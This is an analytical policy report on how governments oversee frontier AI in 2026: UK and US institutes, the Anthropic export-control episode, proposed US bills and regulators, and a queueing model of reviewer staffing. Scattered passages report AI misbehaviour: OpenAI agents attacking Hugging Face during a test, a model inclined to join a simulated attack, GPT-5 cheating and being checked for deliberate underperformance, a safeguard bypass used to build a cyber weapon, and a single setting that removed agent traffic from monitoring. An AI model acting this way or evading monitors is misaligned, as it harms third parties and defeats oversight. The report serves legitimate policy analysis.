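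The institute has also made an exception to the usual pay scale. In June 2026 it offered £230,000 to £240,000 for a research chief, according to the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert. The director, an equal co-leader who handles policy and national security, would get £100,000 to £162,500. The research chief would also earn more than the official in charge of the whole department's AI work, for whom the department offered £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. A department can defend one such exception more easily than many. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute still pays less than private companies but attracts good people anyway.

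In early 2026 NIST restricted access for foreign researchers, and Democrats on the House science committee demanded an explanation (AIP's *The Week of Feb 23 2026* (2026)). The rules were not aimed at CAISI in particular, but NIST hosts CAISI, and many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, so such limits make it harder for the small team to hire.

### What the host costs

DSIT exists mainly to promote science and technology. Its annual report lists growth first among its four priorities. The science secretary's foreword covers new zones for data centres, a fund for British AI companies, quantum computers and children's safety online, but does not mention the AI Security Institute. The department's unit for investing in British AI is backed by up to £500 million. There is no public evidence that DSIT has suppressed any of the institute's findings. But the same ministers who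 want AI companies to invest in Britain also want their own staff to find faults in those companies' products, and investment is much easier to measure than the results of that work.

Host departments also take good people from their specialist units. In 2025 DSIT promoted the institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, to run all its AI work, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* calls this a transitional time for the institute. Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became its permanent director in August 2026 (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). The 2025 promotions also gave the institute allies in senior positions, which probably helped when it needed money or exceptions to the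 rules.

The largest drawback is exposure to political change. The British and American units have had equally weak legal protection, but British ministers have treated theirs more favourably. A Conservative government created the British institute, and Labour kept it, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, and let it grow. In the United States, the new administration rewrote the unit's mission, renamed it twice and replaced its leaders, all without a vote in Congress.

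The AI Office is safer in one respect, because the AI Act requires the Commission to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission can reorganise the office, underfund it or reassign its best staff, but removing that duty would require the European Parliament and the member states to amend the Act. They last did so in July 2026, to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

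## The United States in 2026: export controls, a task force and proposals for a new regulator

No American law requires a developer to let the government test a frontier model before release. Even so, in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of one of its own because officials asked it to. Commerce relied on an existing export law, and for the rest of the year officials, companies and members of Congress argued about what should replace it.

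### A voluntary review with classified tests

The government's first concern was hacking. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. That announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The order set up a review in four stages:

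1. A group of agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), builds a classified benchmark, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).
2. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.
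4. Officials from several agencies review the model, which stays in secure storage with a log of everyone who uses it (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)).

The Commerce Department manages these reviews. By October it had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark measures cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking might therefore never count as covered.

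The order also rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute anyway. Critics disagreed about whether the review was too weak or too strong. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had most of the parts of a workable system but should have made it compulsory. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the review was compulsory in practice from the start, and the events of the next few weeks favoured that view.

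### Anthropic switches off two models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

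Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. It had released Fable 5 to the public earlier that week.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and make a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly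 Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors.

Anthropic later said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. That makes the government's alarm easier to understand, though it doesn't show that Fable was more dangerous than its competitors.

Politics made the decision harder to judge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Officials may have acted only on the evidence about Fable, but they had published no standard that others could use to check whether they had.

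The two sides settled in less than three weeks. On 26 June Commerce let approved American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the behaviour Amazon reported and passes the request to an older model. It also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms resemble the conditions on a licence, although no statute had created such a licence. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of going to court, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

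OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day that Commerce partly relented. At the government's request, OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection to making such a process "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional.

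### Is using a model an export?

American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and they can apply inside the country. If a company in Ohio shows controlled source code to an engineer from Brazil, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil. This is called a "deemed export", and it occurs only when there is a "release" of the technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot counts as an export. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the source code or the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

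Commerce's best reply is that a rival can learn a lot from a model's answers alone. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, so foreign users could copy some of Fable's abilities without obtaining its weights. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules exclude the finished program from deemed exports.

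Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The rules define technology to include information necessary for making or using controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count. But this reading would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the model from giving such instructions. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

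A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether Commerce read the law correctly.

### A fast tool with poor aim

Even if the order was lawful, it restricted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, every American, including criminals, could have kept using Fable. The order led to a general halt only because the company had no identity check. A developer that builds one could comply with a similar order by cutting off only its foreign customers.

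Export law also does little about accidents inside a company. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Commerce could have required a licence for OpenAI's foreign staff to use the model, but American staff could have run the same test without one.

The great advantage of export law was speed. Commerce already had the statute, the lawyers and a procedure for acting against one company, and it stopped two models in an evening. A new agency would have needed years of legislation and recruitment before it could do the same. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, meaning that existing rules are put to a new use. The courts supported the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission when it stretched civil rights law, but they have not yet supported Commerce's reading of export law.

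Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the government has not chosen between two tests of whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. The first would restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. The second would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common. Anthropic's defence relied on the first test. The second is easier to administer and lets officials act before an ability spreads too far to control, but it could cover almost every frontier model. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests models, but no published rule links its results to any restriction.

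Mistakes in export controls can hurt American companies. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls have repeatedly pushed foreign buyers of products such as satellites and encryption towards other suppliers. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the power to shut off Fable a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to rely less on American AI.

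Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard way to evaluate models, and for remedies in proportion to the problem. The Fable dispute supports this well, since it ended with a filter on one kind of request. Under a statute, an agency could have ordered that filter, set a deadline and given Anthropic a way to appeal.

### Unpublished rules

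On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework for its voluntary reviews on time, but it would not say what the framework contained (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

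Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that nobody outside knew whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. This mattered in September, when the White House briefly kept new American models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Keeping the tests secret is sensible because a hostile government could learn from them what the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. This does not justify keeping the whole framework secret, but an official told reporters that the administration would not necessarily publish even the unclassified parts.

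Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes publishing a threshold and keeping the tests classified. Export rules for hardware already work this way. A chipmaker can look up the processor speed at which controls begin without knowing which military uses of faster chips worry planners.

Without published rules, a company whose model the government holds back cannot show that it met the standard. Its competitors cannot tell whether they were treated the same way, and a court would have little to compare the decision with. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under the present system. The NIH, by contrast,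 requires university biosafety committees to publish their minutes.

The think tank wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. Conner, its vice president for technology policy, returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), when the framework was still unpublished.

### Two House bills and three designs

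Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began working on a statute before the Fable dispute. In early June they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which gave most of the work to CAISI. On 23 July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI. Between those dates Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body.

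| | Great American AI Act, June draft | Hassabis's proposal, 14 July | FRONTIER Act, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | CAISI | A new standards body | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Main powers | Broadly the duties that later went to the Under Secretary | Tests before release, voluntary at first and later a condition of US release | Rules for safety frameworks, licences for private assessors, incident reports |
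| Money | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Industry funding | No authorised funds, very limited fees |
| Hiring | Technical experts could earn more than the federal pay scale allows | Not settled | No special authority |

If Congress passed it, the FRONTIER Act would go further than California's SB 53. Much as in California, developers would publish safety frameworks and report on new models and incidents. Private "independent verification organisations", licensed by the Under Secretary, would assess developers, an arrangement close to the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2023. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's training, release or internal use. Export controls gave the Commerce Department only some of these powers, and in a clumsy form.

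The bill is much weaker on capacity. The June draft would have authorized ten times CAISI's present budget, though Congress would still have had to vote for the money each year. Congress could also fund the new Under Secretary through an ordinary spending law, but the bill specifies no amount. Without special pay, the office would have to recruit AI specialists on the same terms that have made hiring hard for other government units.

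All the required rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law. If the Secretary took 60 days to find an Under Secretary and public comment on draft rules took another 60, the office would have 60 days left to hire people, write the drafts, read the comments and finish the rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 100 days because it took over a working staff, but the FRONTIER Act would create an office beside CAISI without transferring CAISI's staff to it.

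The Under Secretary would also lack independence. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this official, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The appointment method may be left over from the June draft, in which the Secretary chose CAISI's director. The sponsors could easily correct it, and they could also add funding. By early December the bill had not become law.

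The leading developers had their own proposals for Congress. OpenAI's, published in early June, would make CAISI's review compulsory but would not let CAISI block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan objects that such a review has force only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with every release. On 10 June, two days before it received the export letter, Anthropic proposed compulsory testing modelled on aviation, with the government able to block or reverse a release.

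OpenAI wanted federal law to replace state laws such as California's SB 53. Khan also warns that if Congress cancelled the state rules immediately and the federal tests took years to develop, little would be enforced in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act carries part of this risk because it would stop states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI.

### A regulator like the stockbrokers'

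Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, nonprofit corporation that oversees American stockbrokers. The law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join. Members fund FINRA through fees based partly on their revenue and trading. FINRA inspects its members and can fine a firm or ban a broker from the industry.

FINRA can pay for specialists without asking Congress for money, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and can overturn its penalties on appeal.

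Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing its own FINRA-based proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) supports the general idea but lists several problems. Vinh Nguyen was formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

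**Independence.** Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of the ratings were far too generous. FINRA reduces this conflict of interest by giving members of the public more board seats than the industry. Nguyen and colleagues would go further by limiting what AI companies fund. Companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards, and outside institutions such as the research organisation RAND would carry out the evaluations.

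This is a good answer for the standards but a less complete one for the evaluations, because the companies would still make multiyear financial commitments to the system as a whole. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can withstand one member's anger much more easily than a body with six members could.

An AI evaluator would discover things that a foreign army would want, which FINRA's inspectors usually don't, and its early access to every leading model would make it a major target for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of it to protect these secrets, the public would learn very little. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, detailed findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. The White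 House's August framework discloses much less, since outsiders cannot even see the threshold.

Developers now decide what an outside evaluator may see, one release at a time. Under the proposal, each company's funding agreement would also guarantee access for several years, including to models the company uses only internally. An evaluator could then publish an unwelcome result without losing access the next month. The agreement would not bind a company that never signed it, and a signatory could bargain hard when its agreement came up for renewal.

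Those last two weaknesses both come from the lack of a statute. FINRA works because the law requires brokers to join and lets the SEC overrule FINRA. The White House could encourage AI companies to set up a similar body, but only Congress could make membership compulsory or give a supervisor powers like the SEC's over it.

Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that anyone can certify a frontier model with confidence yet. They suggest certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one set of test results, and labelling early evaluations provisional.

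### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, is not among the six. The companies promised stronger internal controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. The accord also encourages them to meet regularly to set standards.

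A few days later the White House launched a task force to carry out the accord. It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), also by Nguyen, predicts that Clayton will let the six companies form a self-regulatory body. It suggests adding members from banking, health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups, who could object publicly if the companies ignored their advice.

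The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, so it should finish in mid-February 2027. It began by commissioning the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The task force's members have different views on regulating AI. Curi reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, a vice chair, worries that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, argues that detailed legislation could become obsolete almost immediately.

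Kupor told Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among federal agencies, though he thought it was too early to know. IBM's Christina Montgomery proposed much the same approach in 2023, and Britain tried it, but no sector regulator there was responsible for checking frontier models before release. Kupor also heads the federal personnel office, so he is well placed to help with the hiring problem any of these designs would face.

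### Auditors by the end of December

On 3 December the White House published dates for the companies' promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

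The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work with nothing definite to audit against. The standards are also internal, and Khan criticised OpenAI's June plan for a similar reason. The plan's auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, and could miss that the framework was too weak.

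Kupor and other officials think securities law gives these arrangements more force than they appear to have. If an auditor tells the board that a model is unsafe and the company tells investors the opposite, investors can sue and the SEC can investigate. Google, Meta and Nvidia already face this threat because their shares trade publicly. It could grow for OpenAI and Anthropic, which by the end of June had both filed confidentially to sell shares.

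But securities law protects people who buy shares. A company must not mislead them about risks that would matter to an investor, but it can meet that duty by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Some serious risks to the public might also have little effect on the share price until the harm occurred.

### California goes to court

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). An existing office brought the suit under general law, without a specialist AI regulator.

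A lawsuit gives the state some powers that CAISI lacks. OpenAI has to respond even if it does not want to cooperate, and the state can ask the court to order the company to hand over internal documents. The state also does not depend on OpenAI for access to its next model, so it has less reason to worry about offending the company.

Litigation is slow, however. Commerce shut down Fable within hours of sending a letter, while California filed its case four months after the attack and may wait years for a judgment. No regulator has set a standard for running such tests safely, so the state will also have to persuade a judge or jury about what a careful developer would have foreseen, probably with experts on both sides.

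Suing under general law gives the state some protection from federal preemption. The FRONTIER Act would block some new state laws on frontier AI, but a suit like this one does not need a new law.

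## How many reviewers each design needs: a worked comparison for late 2026

Suppose a government wants specialists to test every major frontier model before release. The number of people it must hire depends on how many developers there are, how often they release models, how long each review takes and how many people work on it. There is reasonable evidence for the first three numbers but very little for the last.

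### Choosing the numbers

A handful of companies build the most powerful systems, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Segreto (2026) found in *The Release Clock* that Anthropic's average gap between major releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years. At the 2026 rates, these two companies together release about 23 models a year, so a total of 24 for all companies is low unless the government skips minor updates.

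The June executive order suggests 30 days for the review. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is similar, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Actual reviews have often been much shorter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had a week or less with two of Anthropic's 2025 models. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

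*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two visits that offer the best clues to team size. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could remove an agent's traffic from monitoring altogether. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they could not query the model involved.

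Both jobs were much narrower than a full review. The figure of ten people is an assumption: two each for hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of human control, and safeguards, plus two to run the tests and write the report.

### Why twenty reviewers are too few

By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average number of items in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each item takes. Here that is 24 reviews a year × 30/365 of a year, or 1.97. On average, about two reviews run at once, so about 20 people are at work.

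A government that hired exactly 20 people would have two crews of ten. With no sick leave or holidays, they could finish 24.3 reviews a year, which leaves spare capacity of about a third of a review.

Five models might then arrive in one month instead of two. If releases came at random, this would happen in about one month in 19, but competitors' releases may cluster more than chance would predict. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both launched models on 22 September. If all five arrive on the first day, two reviews start immediately, two wait 30 days and the last waits 60. Because new models keep arriving at the usual rate, the team would need nine years to clear the extra three.

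In the simplest queue, one crew handles one case at a time, cases arrive at random and review times vary widely. The average wait before a review starts is ρ/(1−ρ) times the average review time, where ρ is the share of time the crew is busy. If the crew is busy 80 percent of the time, the average wait is four times the average review time, or 120 days when reviews average 30 days. At 95 percent, it is 19 times, or 570 days. A crew can reduce a backlog only by using time that would otherwise be idle, and going from 80 to 95 percent busy removes three quarters of that time.

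Waits are about half as long if every review takes the same time, and they are also shorter if several crews share one queue. The table uses the multi-crew version of the formula and assumes 24 releases a year.

| Pooled team | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people (two crews) | 99% | About three years, once the backlog has built up |
| 30 people (three crews) | 66% | 13 days |
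| 40 people (four crews) | 49% | 2.5 days |
| 50 people (five crews) | 39% | Half a day |

If the 30 days start when the developer submits its model, a team of 30 would often run late. Forty is more realistic, and leave and illness would push that up a little. The crews would review models only half the time and could spend the rest building new tests. Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff, and the EU AI Office has roughly 165 people for all its tasks, according to Forkast.

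### One pooled team or eight regulators

Now suppose the government gives the work to eight existing regulators, such as those for banks, medicines and aviation. Each needs at least six specialists, because a smaller group could not cover the main technical subjects when someone was away. That makes 48 people, eight more than the pooled team, but no regulator could staff a ten-person review alone.

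Giving each regulator a full crew would take 80 people. If the regulators divided the releases equally, the average wait would be about ten days, four times as long as with a pooled team of 40. Two models could be waiting at one regulator while another's crew had nothing to review.

Separate teams may also apply different standards. Bank supervisors used to assign a team to each bank and give it a lot of freedom. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) recounts that the 2008 financial crisis exposed inconsistent standards, and that many teams believed their own bank was above average. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank then reorganised supervision.

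The eight regulators know things that a pooled team would not learn from testing the model alone. A bank regulator can find out which lenders have connected a model to their payment systems and who can switch it off. A medicines regulator knows how busy hospital staff use on-screen warnings, and will probably hear about the first patient the model harms.

With the same 48 people, a government could have a pooled team of 40 and one AI specialist in each of the eight regulators. The specialists would tell the testers how each industry uses a model and explain the test results to their colleagues. A regulator with only one specialist would have no backup if that person left. Having two in each would bring the total to 56.

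### Inspectors who stay at the company

Release-based reviews miss models that developers use only internally. Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work inside each developer continuously, with employee-like access, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Anthropic's chief executive has promised ongoing access of this kind.

Staffing then depends on the number of companies instead of the number of releases. An American nuclear plant has at least two inspectors, and at that level the government would need 12 people for six developers. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank groups in 2014, and at that level six developers would need 90 to 120.

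A burst of releases would not create the same queue, because the inspectors would already know the company's systems. But they might grow too friendly with the people they inspect, so Charnock et al. suggest that the inspectors' colleagues outside the company periodically check their findings. Having eight regulators would be especially wasteful under this design. If each sent two people to each of six developers, the government would need 96 inspectors, and every developer would have to host eight separate teams.

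### Paying them

There is less evidence on pay than on releases. Britain's institute still pays less than private companies, even with exceptions to the usual pay scale. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has trouble recruiting people who understand how companies train and deploy models, whom AI companies also want to hire.

Suppose a laboratory would pay each reviewer $300,000 a year more than the government scale allows. Matching that pay for 40 reviewers would cost an extra $12 million a year, which is more than CAISI's whole budget but only 12 percent of the $100 million a year in the June draft of the Great American AI Act. The gap could be much larger for senior researchers, whose pay often includes shares.

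The pay rules may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the money, and each of the eight regulators would need its own exception to them. If a unit without an exception fills only half of its 40 posts, it will have 20 reviewers for 24 releases a year, and its queue will keep growing.

### How much of the work can AI do?

AI tools can greatly shorten a well-defined audit. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes an AI agent that tested the security of models for predicting patients' outcomes. The agent completed six versions of the task in about 25 minutes, while a manual audit would take weeks. AI tools have also helped evaluate frontier models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many instances of it cheating.

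AI models have done worse on open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). During the OpenAI investigation, the evaluators had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

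Automated checks can also miss the most important problem. Charnock and colleagues cite an experimental Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The company's automated alignment tests, which look for harmful tendencies, had found nothing severe.

Suppose that running tests and reading logs takes 60 percent of the hours in a review, and that AI tools cut those hours by 90 percent. The other 40 percent stays the same, so the review takes 46 percent of the original hours, and about five people can do the work of ten. Even if the tools cut the time for tests and logs to zero, the review would still need four people.

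Regulators would have to adopt such tools first. In a 2025 survey of financial supervisors reported by S&P Global, 2 percent described sustained use of generative AI, while 30 percent of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it.

### What a late start costs

METR measures AI progress with a "50 percent time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

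If the trend continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2<sup>m/3.6</sup> in m months:

| Time to build the body | Growth in the horizon | Horizon on opening day, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours, about two working weeks |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours, nearly seven working weeks |
| 24 months | 102 times | 2,743 hours, well over a working year |

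If a body designed its tests two years before it opened, most of them would be far too easy by opening day. Replacing them would also be hard, because METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and few people would be willing to spend a year completing one.

The doubling time looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Over two years, though, a 10 percent error in either direction would mean growth of 67 times with the slower trend or 170 times with the faster one.

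The hundredfold figure does not mean a hundred times more danger. Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. For AI, getting from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than getting from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that ordinary work is far messier than METR's tasks. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason to doubt that models will soon do a year of office work on their own. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked.

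Delay would also leave models unreviewed whether or not capabilities improve. At 24 releases a year, 12 models would come out unreviewed during a six-month wait and 48 during a two-year wait. The number of releases could also grow. If it doubled every year, a body that opened after two years would face 96 a year and keep about 79 people at work on average. Yearly doubling may overestimate the growth, since the gap between OpenAI's releases shrank by only a third in the latest year.

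### Which assumptions change the ranking

With the starting numbers, a pooled team in an embedded unit, which can open in about six months, ranks first for pre-release reviews. A dedicated body with the same team comes second if it takes 24 months to open. The eight regulators come last because none can staff a full review. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | People at work on average, pooled team | Does the ranking change? |
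|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | |
| 48 releases a year | 39 | No |
| One-week reviews | 5 | No, but reviewers find less |
| Full reviews for 8 models, and one week with three people for the other 16 | 7 or 8 | No |
| Five people per review | 10 | Perhaps, because each of the eight regulators can now staff one |
| Dedicated body opens in 6 months | 20 | Yes, the embedded unit loses its head start |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 20 | No, but two years' delay means 11-fold growth instead of 102-fold |

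Sorting releases by importance saves the most work without making every review shallow. But someone has to decide which releases are minor, and developers would have a reason to describe large changes as small. The workload also depends on how many models the law covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's computing threshold by the end of 2028. If 100 of them needed a full review in the same year, about 82 people would be at work on average.

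Using the eight regulators could be the best design if the task were checking how businesses use AI. A bank regulator with hundreds of lending systems to inspect could keep its own specialists busy, so pooling specialists across regulators would save less, and the regulator's knowledge of banks would matter more.

Even a badly understaffed embedded unit starts well ahead of a dedicated body, unless that body takes over a working staff, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. If pay rules leave 30 of the unit's 40 posts empty, the remaining ten people can do 12 reviews a year and finish about 18 before the dedicated body opens. That body then reviews all 24 releases a year and needs another year and a half to match the unit's growing total.

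These totals treat every review as equally useful. If the unit could only advise developers and the dedicated body could block a release, one review by the dedicated body might prevent more harm than all 18 earlier reviews.
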